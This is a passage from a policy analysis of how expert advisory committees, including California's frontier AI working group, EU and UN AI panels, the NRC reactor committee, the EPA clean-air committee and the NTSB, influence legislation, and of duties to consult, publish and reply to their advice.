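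Critics reply that the new members will say whatever the government wants. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by someone who had worked with two of the Homeland Security committees, calls that outcome "guaranteed". Whitman's arsenic committee shows that it isn't. But like-minded advisers are useful only if they know the subject, and Murphy's main doubt about the vaccine committee was whether its members did. Mass dismissals also make honest agreement less convincing, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the next committee agrees with the government or fears it.

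Fixed, staggered terms would address much of both sides' concern. Suppose a committee has 16 members serving four-year terms, with four terms ending each year, and nobody can remove a member early without a stated cause. A new president's appointees would hold four seats after one year, eight after two and twelve after three. The election would change the committee without abruptly ending an inquiry, and an outgoing president could not fill most of the seats in one year.

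Feinstein and Hemel suggest more specific membership rules, such as a limit on how many members may come from one party. Rules about expertise alone may not be enough. Congress set expertise requirements for the EPA's clean-air science committee, but its members' politics still shifted with the party in the White House.

Staggered terms would do little to make a committee of officials independent, because its members serve by virtue of their posts and a new governor can fill many of those posts at once. Adding a few voting members whom the governor neither appoints nor supervises, such as a city's traffic engineer or an expert chosen by the legislature, would help more.

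## Tracing AI advice into law: California, national and international panels

Unlike FDA panels, AI committees seldom vote on a single question. They usually publish long reports, and the laws that follow have dozens of clauses, so almost any report will resemble almost any law in places. Committee members and politicians also gain by claiming a connection, because members get credit for the law and politicians can say that experts approve of it.

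### Four checks on a claim of influence

Dated documents can test such a claim in four ways:

1. Set each recommendation beside the later law, and note what lawmakers changed or left out as well as what they kept.
2. Read the bills and drafts from before the advice, in case the idea was already there.
3. See whether lawmakers cited the advice, and for which provisions.
4. Find out who else was proposing the same thing at the time.

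A match between a report and a law is better evidence of influence when it is distinctive. A committee that recommends "transparency" will find some in most AI laws, but a shared sentence or an unusual number is hard to explain except by copying. Citations need more care because they are easy to add. A legislator can cite a report in support of a clause written a year earlier, and opponents can cite the same report against it.

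### California's two attempts at a frontier AI law

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

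Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, as quoted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the next bill. Newsom had in effect said what kind of advice would make a new bill acceptable to him. He asked three people to provide it: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

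Their working group, which included 20 other scholars, published a draft on March 18, 2025, and its final report on June 17. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and declined to argue for or against any particular bill. They recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers, that outsiders assess the models, and that the state collect reports of harmful incidents.

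Wiener had already introduced a successor, SB 53. In February he said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The versions of the two bills show what was there before the report and what came after it:

| Provision | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53 with July 2025 committee amendments | SB 53 as signed |
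|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | No | Yes | Yes, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, including contractors | Only for employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same deadlines, fewer kinds of incident |
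| Independent audits | Yes | No | Yearly from 2030 | No |
| Updating who is covered | By a new state board | No | By the Attorney General | By the legislature, on the technology department's advice |

### Which provisions came from the report

The whistleblower protection was in the bill by March 5, almost two weeks before the group's draft appeared, so it cannot have originated in the report. *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, summarizes the March 5 version. That version barred developers from retaliating against staff who disclosed AI risks and provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047.

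The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents are better candidates for advice that became law. They were absent from the March 27 version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but appeared in the July 8 version, three weeks after the final report. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) covered the change the next day, and Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, announced that the amendments would codify the working group's recommendations.

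But Wiener had already proposed both duties in 2024, so the report more likely affected when he brought them back. He left them out of the March 27 version, when the group had published only a draft, and added them after the final report gave him the backing of experts Newsom had chosen.

The law's incident-reporting rules follow the advice more closely. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a hybrid system, in which developers must report and users may. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report and allows any member of the public to do so. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

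However, the law covers much less than the report proposed. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a system that could reveal harms nobody had thought to list in advance, and they cited other industries where governments collect reports of near misses. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, and three of them count only if harm has already occurred. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model under this provision only if the theft leads to death or injury.

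The incident reporting section of the group's report builds on an earlier recommendation from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal body. According to a footnote, some of the same people wrote both. The recommendation thus went from a federal committee to a state working group and then into state law. A search limited to its effects on federal rules would have missed this.

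### Copied sentences and a missing phrase

The strongest textual evidence is in the law's opening findings, where the legislature explains its reasons. One finding names the working group and another cites its report. Five more reuse wording from five of the group's eight principles, sometimes almost word for word. The drafters almost certainly had the report when they wrote the findings.

Findings impose no duties, though, so copying them is better evidence that the drafters wanted the group's authority than that the group determined the rules. In one of the copied sentences, Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency, but the law's version leaves out third-party evaluations.

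By July the phrase was gone and the bill did not require audits. The committee's staff recommended yearly audits from 2030. They quoted the report at length on why developers should not be the only judges of their own models, and noted that a bill passed in New York required audits. Wiener agreed and the requirement was added, but the legislature then removed it. This is the best-documented case of the report influencing the bill, because the record includes a draft without the requirement, a written reason that relies on the report, and an amended text with the requirement.

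One citation in the same staff analysis is misleading, because the legislature cited Bommasani and colleagues while adding a kind of test they had advised against. The group had warned that computing power alone is an imperfect way to decide which developers a law should cover. The staff cited that concern as a reason to add a revenue test of $100 million, a figure taken from a proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. But in the same report, the group had also cautioned against tests based on a company's characteristics, because small firms can build risky models too.

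### What the legislature removed

The committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes the legislature had made by September to satisfy opponents. Besides removing the audits, the legislature raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. They send confidential summaries to the state instead.

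The Attorney General also lost a proposed power to update the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the technology department reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations, which the legislature is free to ignore. The law, which grew partly out of advice, therefore uses an advisory process in place of a proposed enforcement power. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

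San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traced the narrower whistleblower provisions to amendments made between September 2 and 5. Wiener told the reporter he could not recall the details, his office declined to name the people involved, and the legislature withheld its direct communications with him. Dated drafts can show what changed and when, but not who asked for the changes. Wiener's staff did acknowledge talks with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic.

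The article overstates both the working group's advice and how far lawmakers narrowed it. It reports that the group recommended protecting contractors and other third parties, but Bommasani and colleagues only set out the benefits and costs of doing so. A reader would therefore wrongly conclude that lawmakers had rejected a firm recommendation. The article also describes the law as protecting people only after harm has occurred. In fact, the statute protects an eligible employee who warns of a danger beforehand, if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An eligible employee may also report a breach of the Act itself.

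### How much credit the group deserves

Almost everyone involved credited the report. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) calls the law "responsive to" the report's recommendations, and Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said more cautiously that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

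Opponents of the bill also relied on the report. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the final Assembly debate, reproduces letters from both sides. Anthropic supported the bill as an application of the group's "trust but verify" approach. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the report against the revenue test, which was fair. They also quoted its advice to be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities. This was less convincing because the advice concerned wide disclosure, while the provision they opposed sends confidential summaries to a state office.

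Others had been pushing for the same rules. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), a statement from another co-sponsor, describes the law as the end of a multi-year campaign. Before the July amendments, New York's legislature had passed a frontier AI bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. Several large developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so a law requiring them was less of a burden than it would have been two years earlier.

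The group probably contributed most by making a narrower version of Wiener's bill acceptable to Newsom, who would have found it awkward to veto rules that his own experts supported. That counts as influence, since without the report the publication and reporting duties might have come later or met a second veto. But Newsom might have signed a disclosure law anyway, because his veto message had already said that "safety protocols must be adopted". Correspondence between his office and Wiener's from early 2025 could show whether he had agreed to such a law before the group finished its work.

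A second California law, SB 813, is less clearly a result of the panel's advice. It sets up a voluntary system in which independent organizations assess AI models, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that it became law on September 9, 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says that it "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel. But McNerney introduced the bill on February 21, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, which was almost a month before the panel's draft. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives the bill's source as Fathom, an organization outside the legislature. The panel's support may have helped the bill pass, but the idea did not come from the panel.

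### Europe's expert group and the AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society. In April 2019 they published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
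- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, include separate articles on human oversight, data governance, transparency, and accuracy and robustness. In the memorandum accompanying the proposal, the Commission said it had derived the minimum requirements from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organizations had tested. This is better evidence of the group's influence than a politician's praise at a signing ceremony, because the drafters were describing where particular requirements came from. The final Act's preamble also lists all seven principles, although the Act leaves environmental wellbeing mostly to voluntary codes.

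The group deserves less credit for the decision to legislate at all. Ursula von der Leyen promised an AI law in July 2019 while campaigning to lead the Commission. The guidelines were voluntary and might have stayed so without that promise.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, thought companies had too much weight in it. He wrote in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, the chair, a former president of Nokia, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and industry members then insisted on dropping the term "red lines". The published guidelines listed these uses as "critical concerns". Metzinger called the process "ethics washing"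 but considered the guidelines the best available anywhere.

The later history of the red lines complicates his complaint. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals, and the AI Act prohibits harmful forms of social scoring. The Act does not restrict autonomous weapons, because it doesn't apply to military systems. Industry members could soften a document that needed their agreement, but they could not decide what the Commission and the European Parliament would do later. Still, the ban is weak evidence of the group's influence, because China's social credit system had already made social scoring notorious in Europe.

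### The European AI Board

The European Artificial Intelligence Board comes closest to a direct test of a committee made up of officials. Under the AI Act, each of the 27 member states appoints one representative. The EU's data protection supervisor attends as an observer, and the Commission's AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat. Scientists sit on a separate panel.

The Board helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. It can send the Commission written opinions and recommendations without being asked, and the Commission can reject them. The Board's members have information the Commission needs, such as which national regulators lack staff and which rules companies find hard to interpret.

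The Board first met formally in September 2024. Its most visible act came in August 2025, when it and the Commission both concluded that a new code of practice was an adequate way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show compliance with the Act. Outside experts had drafted the code in a process that the AI Office organized. The two bodies' agreement is not evidence that the Board changed the Commission's mind.

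The Board may have influenced the Commission's proposal that November to delay the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Several governments had wanted a delay, but they had not relied on the Board to say so. Sweden's prime minister had publicly called for a pause in June, and companies were lobbying for one too. Better evidence of the Board's influence would be a draft Commission guideline, a dated Board opinion objecting to part of it, and a final version with that part changed.

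Even without such evidence, the Commission has a reason to listen to the Board, because the governments represented on it also vote on EU legislation in the Council and can block or amend the Commission's future proposals. Arizona's governor had no such reason. If the Board proves influential, the governments' power over legislation may explain it, and a committee of officials who all work for the same governor would probably have less influence.

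### Two American committees

Congress provided for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in a law that took effect in 2021. In 2022, the Commerce Department named the committee's first 27 members, who came from companies, universities and nonprofits. They were to advise the President on a wide range of AI issues, including research, competitiveness, jobs and civil rights. Their first annual report, in May 2023, recommended 24 actions.

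Some of these recommendations resemble later government action. The committee urged the government to fill vacant AI leadership posts and create new ones, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. But many people inside and outside government wanted clearer responsibility for AI at the time, so the order may not reflect the committee's influence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so counting every match from 2023 would overstate the committee's lasting effect.

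The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had more famous members but did not last as long. The Department of Homeland Security announced it in April 2024 with 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders and elected officials. The homeland security secretary chaired it. In November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on who should do what to keep AI safe in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. About two months later, the department dismissed the board's members, along with those of its other committees.

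That was too little time to see whether companies changed their behaviour. The executives who helped to write the framework also ran some of the companies it advised, so they could have recommended things their companies already did. A later survey might then find high compliance even if the framework had changed nothing. To rule this out, a researcher would have to record each company's practices before the board first met.

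### The United Nations panel

The UN Secretary-General set up a 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, was published on September 19, 2024, and made seven recommendations, including an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. Three days later, the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to both.

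Three days is far too short for the report to have persuaded 193 governments, and a draft of the compact had included the scientific panel since April. The advisory body may have influenced that draft through its interim report of December 2023, which called for regular scientific assessments of AI. But others made similar proposals that year, often modeled on the UN's climate panel, and the British government had already commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. The advisory body did not originate this popular idea, but it probably helped turn it into a UN institution.

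The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, with 40 members serving in a personal capacity. It approved the first members in February 2026 over US objections. The Assembly asked the panel to present a yearly summary of the evidence at the dialogue, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The summaries are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

That restriction makes the panel more acceptable to governments, but it also makes the panel's influence harder to trace, because there are no recommendations to compare with later laws. Researchers will have to look for governments that cite its findings or, as better evidence, change their stated view of a risk soon after the panel reports on it.

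### Single questions and standing councils

The groups with the clearest results had a narrow question and decision-makers waiting for the answer. California's working group had about nine months to advise a governor who had just vetoed a bill and promised to act. The UN body reported while governments were negotiating a text. The national AI committee could comment on almost anything, but no specific person or body had to make a decision after receiving its reports.

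This comparison makes the short-lived groups look more effective than they are, because politicians tend to create them when they already intend to act. Newsom would probably have faced another frontier AI bill in 2025 regardless of what he asked Li and her colleagues to do. A deadline and specific questions are not enough to make a group effective, since New York City's task force had both and still achieved little.

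Short-lived groups also can't defend their advice. California's working group had already delivered its final report when the legislature dropped the audits in September 2025, and lawmakers had no duty to ask whether the remaining bill still matched it. A standing council could have published an objection that week. It could also revisit questions as the technology changes, which matters for a law that defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

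As with the biosecurity board, a standing council's proposals may also be used years later or somewhere else. The national AI committee's proposal on incident reporting was used in California, a state the committee did not advise. Critics who count only prompt responses from the parent agency will undervalue this work. But later use depends on somebody finding the proposal, and in California it helped that some of the people who wrote it also wrote the new report.

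A government could combine the two designs by giving a standing council one question at a time, each with a deadline. California's yearly review of its definitions comes close, since the technology department must answer a set question by a set date. The department's first report will allow a fairly clean test of whether its advice influences legislation, because researchers can compare any change the legislature makes to those definitions in 2027 with the recommendation and the bills that came before it.

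## Duties to consult, publish and reply

California's legislature can ignore the technology department's advice on its AI definitions without giving a reason. Some other laws leave officials just as free to reject advice but make it harder to do so quietly. They impose four main duties, which differ in who pays when officials ignore the advice:

| Duty | What officials must do | Who bears the cost of ignoring the advice |
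|---|---|---|
| Consult | Ask the committee before deciding | Mostly the people exposed to the risk, since officials have done their duty once they have asked |
| Publish | Release the advice | Officials who have to defend the decision in public, and sometimes the company the committee criticized |
| Reply | Answer by a deadline, usually with reasons | Officials who have to put a refusal in writing |
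| Explain to a court | Give reasons for departing from the advice that a judge can review | The agency, which may lose its rule, and the challengers, who have to pay for a lawsuit |

### Secret advice about the Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for a permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, later known as Fermi 1. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told it privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

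*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, disclosed the committee's conclusions to the members of Congress who oversaw the agency. The AEC offered them the report on the condition that they keep it confidential, and they refused. The AEC also turned down a request from Michigan's governor. That August it voted 3–1 to issue the permit, with Murray against.

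The advice had some influence even while it was secret. The utilities agreed to run tests, and the AEC required them to resolve the safety concerns before getting an operating licence. But people in Michigan could not judge whether that condition was strict enough without reading the committee's findings.

The AEC argued that publishing the committee's reports would make it less candid, and an insurance executive worried that experts would decline to serve. Congressional staff thought it unreasonable to expect members to change their findings because the public would read them. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law, required it to review every licence application for a commercial power reactor, and made its reports public except for classified material.

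Fermi 1 had a serious accident in October 1966, when a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The committee had complained ten years earlier about a general lack of evidence, so the accident supports its complaint only loosely.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, added a duty to reply. Its 1981 regulation, *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, gives it 90 days to answer the committee's proposals for new rules. The NRC must publish both the proposal and its answer, and give reasons if it rejects or postpones the proposal.

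The best evidence of the committee's influence comes from cases where it asked for something an applicant had not planned. In 1959 it would not call a novel reactor at Piqua, Ohio, safe without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 2020 it listed unresolved risks in a small reactor designed by NuScale, including that the chain reaction could restart if boron in the coolant became diluted. NuScale had changed the design by the time the committee reviewed a more powerful version.

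The committee reported that the NRC had carried out, or would carry out, about 85 percent of the committee's fiscal 2023 recommendations in full and the rest in part. This figure, which the committee calculated itself, measures how often the NRC agreed with it. In many reviews, the committee also finds nothing to change. It recommended action on one of the six permits for new reactor sites that the NRC has issued since 2000, asking for more detail on the danger from explosions on the Mississippi River. The NRC's staff then asked the applicant for further analysis.

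### The 2025 order on the reactor committee

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. The order also directs the committee to concentrate on licensing issues that are truly novel (Federal Register, 2025). Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist and critic of the order, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had added members and expertise to handle new reactor designs and would now have to lose members.

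Citing the order, the NRC then exempted two plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from the committee's review of licence renewals. Bowen and colleagues object that an agency should not keep excusing itself from its own regulations.

In November 2026 the NRC moved to change the regulations instead. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the new rule ends automatic review of 85 upcoming renewals and stops the committee from starting general studies without the NRC's approval. The rule also removes emergency planning outside the plant from the committee's remit. The committee's 1966 warning that planning for accidents got too little attention eventually led to minimum federal requirements for emergency plans.

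The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives "significant adverse comments" by December 17, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). But the NRC appoints the committee's members, so his support is weak evidence that the public loses nothing important.

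Part of the change is sensible. Bowen and colleagues, one of whom chaired the NRC, think routine renewals no longer need automatic review, since the committee had already examined all 89 that the NRC approved by July 2025. The NRC's *Strengthen the Role of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes a plan, drawn up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, that proposed ending compulsory reviews to strengthen the committee.

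The main disagreement is about who should choose the cases. Bowen and colleagues want the committee to choose, because the NRC's staff may prefer that it not review their work. A lawyer for General Electric, which built reactors, made the same argument to Congress in 1962. The company stood to gain from fewer reviews, so its support for letting the committee control them carries some weight.

The order could not end the reviews of new reactors or the publication of the committee's reports, because Congress requires both. Only NRC regulations require the renewal reviews and the 90-day reply, and the NRC can repeal those regulations itself.

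The NRC has undertaken 27 rulemakings under the order. Legislators asked the NRC what part the reactor committee had played in them, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). An NRC transcript shows committee members discussing at least one, on reactor licensing and siting, in an open meeting. Such meetings may become harder to hold. Bowen and colleagues warn that a separate White House order limits the sharing of draft rules, while the committee normally has to work in public.

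### Explaining departures on air quality

The Clean Air Act goes further than the nuclear rules by making the EPA justify itself to judges. Every five years, the agency must review its national limits on common air pollutants with help from the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The committee should give its advice about a year before the agency's own deadline, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw. When the EPA proposes a limit, it must summarize that advice and explain any important departure from it, according to an ozone ruling by the federal appeals court that hears these cases (D.C. Circuit, 2013).

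In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit on fine-particle air pollution at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although its advisory committee had recommended 13 to 14. In *Amer Farm Bur Fed, et al v. EPA* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to the agency. The court found that the EPA had not adequately explained why the limit protected public health, according to a summary in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*.

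The committee's advice was only one reason for that ruling. An article in EM magazine notes that the judges also considered that the EPA had departed from its own staff's advice, and that they faulted its reading of two studies of children's health. Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) also stresses how much the career staff's views mattered in the case. The EPA might have won if its staff had supported its decision to overrule the committee.

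The duty does not force the EPA to agree. In 2008 it set the ozone limit at 75 parts per billion, although the committee had advised 60 to 70. The court found that departure reasonable, as The Regulatory Review's *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* (2013) reports. The EPA has more freedom to reject a policy judgment than a scientific one, and the judges thought the committee had not made clear how much of its advice rested on science and how much on a policy judgment about the margin of safety.

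An administrator can also avoid explaining a departure from advice by changing the advisers. After barring grant holders from its committees in 2017, the EPA disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists who had been advising its clean-air committee on particle pollution. The committee told the agency that it lacked some of the necessary expertise. Most of its members then saw no need for an annual limit stricter than the 12 micrograms per cubic metre that the EPA had adopted in 2012. The agency kept that limit in 2020 and, because this matched the majority's view, had no departure to explain.

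The disbanded specialists met without an official role and recommended a limit of 8 to 10, but the EPA had no duty to answer them. In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed the whole committee, and most members of the new one also favoured 8 to 10. The EPA chose 9 in 2024. Critics of the new membership sued. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Brief Opposes Exclusion of Industry Scientists From Key EPA Advisory Committee* supports their claim that a committee without industry scientists breaks FACA's balance requirement.

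The legal duty was the same in 2020 and 2024, but the advice and the limit both changed. The new president might have wanted a stricter limit whatever the committee advised, so the committee's membership may not explain the EPA's decision. But the membership probably explains the change in advice, because the disbanded specialists had recommended the same range as the new committee while the old administration was still in office. Some people served on both groups, so the groups' agreement is slightly weaker evidence.

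The second Trump administration dismissed the committee again in January 2025. That November the EPA asked a court to strike down the limit of 9. The agency has to explain a departure from the committee's advice only when it makes a proposal, and a ruling in its favour would remove the limit without one.

### Replies to accident investigators

Nobody has to follow the NTSB's recommendations, but federal law gives the transport secretary 90 days to answer each one addressed to the department. The secretary has to state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, give a timetable for whatever it will adopt, and explain any refusal in detail. The answers are public. States and companies have no such duty, so Arizona could leave the Tempe recommendations unanswered.

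The NTSB grades how recipients respond to its recommendations. It closes a recommendation as acceptable if the recipient carries it out or finds a good alternative, and as unacceptable if the agency gives up on persuading the recipient. For years it has reported an acceptance rate of a little over 80 percent.

That kind of rate counts only closed recommendations. Suppose the NTSB makes 100 recommendations, closes 60 as acceptable and 15 as unacceptable, and leaves 25 open. The acceptance rate is 80 percent, although recipients have acted on only 60 of the 100 recommendations. Keeping a difficult recommendation open gives the recipient more time and keeps a likely failure out of the rate.

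Adopting a recommendation can take decades. After a 1969 crash in Darien, Connecticut, the NTSB began calling for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Congress required them in 2008, weeks after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. By the NTSB's count, such systems could have prevented more than 150 accidents that killed about 300 people. As with the biosafety rules, legislators acted after a disaster and could draw on advice that had already been written.

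Airliner fuel tanks are better evidence of influence. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, and that December the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the transport department, to make vapour in fuel tanks less likely to ignite. One option was to fill the empty space with nitrogen, but an FAA advisory committee concluded in 2001 that this would cost more than it was worth. FAA engineers then developed a cheaper system, and the FAA issued a rule in 2008. The NTSB had kept the question open after other advisers told the FAA to drop it, though the new technology probably mattered at least as much.

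### Alerts under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives a panel of independent scientists an unusual way to get the European Commission's attention. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model. The process has four steps:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Such models carry extra safety duties.
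2. It sends a reasoned alert that describes the facts and names a contact at the company.
3. The Commission informs the European AI Board, the committee of national representatives.
4. The Commission may then use its powers through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

The scientists can also ask the Commission to request information from a company. The Commission can refuse, but if it agrees, the scientists may get the kind of evidence that New York's task force lacked.

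The word "may" in the fourth step means that Article 90 does not oblige the AI Office to investigate, though the Office must tell the European AI Board about any measures it takes. The article also sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the Office to give reasons for doing nothing, or anyone to publish the alert. If the Office ignores a sound warning, the people exposed to the risk are the first to suffer. Officials would face consequences only if the warning later became public.

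It is too early to judge the system by its use. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and outsiders might not know if the panel had sent an alert since then. The EU could strengthen the process without giving the scientists any power over companies. It could set a deadline for replies, like the NRC's 90 days, though a dangerous model might need an answer within days. It could also require a public summary that leaves out trade secrets and details that could help someone misuse a model.

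### The UK Climate Change Committee

The Climate Change Act 2008 imposes several of these duties on the British government. It must obtain the Climate Change Committee's advice before it sets each five-year limit on national emissions, and must publish its reasons if it chooses a different level from the one the committee recommended. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and ministers must reply by mid-October.

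The first six limits matched the committee's recommendations, but that agreement alone does not show that the committee influenced them. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, examined influence more directly by studying a decade of parliamentary debates and interviewing people involved. They found that politicians from different parties treated the committee as a trusted source, often when arguing for more ambitious policy. Their study is good evidence that the advice helped Parliament question ministers, but it does not show how much the advice reduced emissions.

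### Delay, lawsuits and defensive paperwork

Critics complain that these duties slow decisions, invite lawsuits and make officials write mainly to protect themselves. Gayed argues that the reactor committee had become a second regulator, repeating work the NRC's staff had already finished.

The delay is easiest to measure for reactors, and it is fairly small. Bowen and colleagues estimate that the committee's reviews took up about 3 to 11 percent of the time needed to license new reactors. They put the average cost of a report at $183,000 to $245,000, but companies and NRC staff may spend at least that much again preparing for the reviews.

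The savings from the new rule are also modest. According to Gayed, the NRC expects to save 87.5 hours of work and $23,000 in travel on each licence renewal. The agency's estimates for another part of the rule imply a cost of about $220 an hour, so the total saving would be around $42,000 per renewal, or $3.6 million for all 85. A large 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in about $40,000 an hour. Even if companies' costs were ten times the NRC's figure, the reviews could easily pay for themselves by finding one serious fault in a few hundred renewals.

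Lawsuits are a bigger problem. The 2009 ruling on particles came more than two years after the EPA's decision, and the agency took almost four more years to adopt a stricter limit, with the old one in force throughout. But industry and environmental groups both challenged the 2008 ozone limits, and with so much at stake they would probably have sued even without a committee. The duty to explain mainly gave the judges a more definite question to decide.

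The complaint about paperwork is partly right. *Setting Air Quality Standards* (2009) argues that the law leads the EPA to justify its limits in scientific terms, although science alone cannot determine how much risk people should accept. This gives officials who want to reject advice a reason to present a value judgment as a reading of the data. The ozone ruling eased this pressure somewhat by letting the EPA disagree openly with its advisers about policy. Committees could help by separating their findings about harm from their views on how much protection the public should have.

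None of these cases cleanly separates the effect of a duty from the quality of the committee. The reactor committee had specialist members and the equivalent of 23 full-time federal staff in fiscal 2023, while the biosecurity board's charter provides for less than one. A duty to reply would have made little difference to Arizona's committee on self-driving cars, because the committee gave the state little to reply to. Members' politics can also change while the duty stays the same, as Feinstein and Hemel found for the clean-air committee.

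The effect of a duty to reply is hard to isolate. The NTSB looks like the best place to test it, because the same investigators write to the transport department, which has to answer, and to companies and states, which don't. But a simple comparison would favour the recipients without the duty, because a company can rewrite a training manual in weeks, while a federal rule usually takes years. Comparing the department's record before and after it acquired the duty would be fairer, but the 1974 law that required the replies also made the NTSB fully independent of the department, so the comparison could not show which change mattered more.
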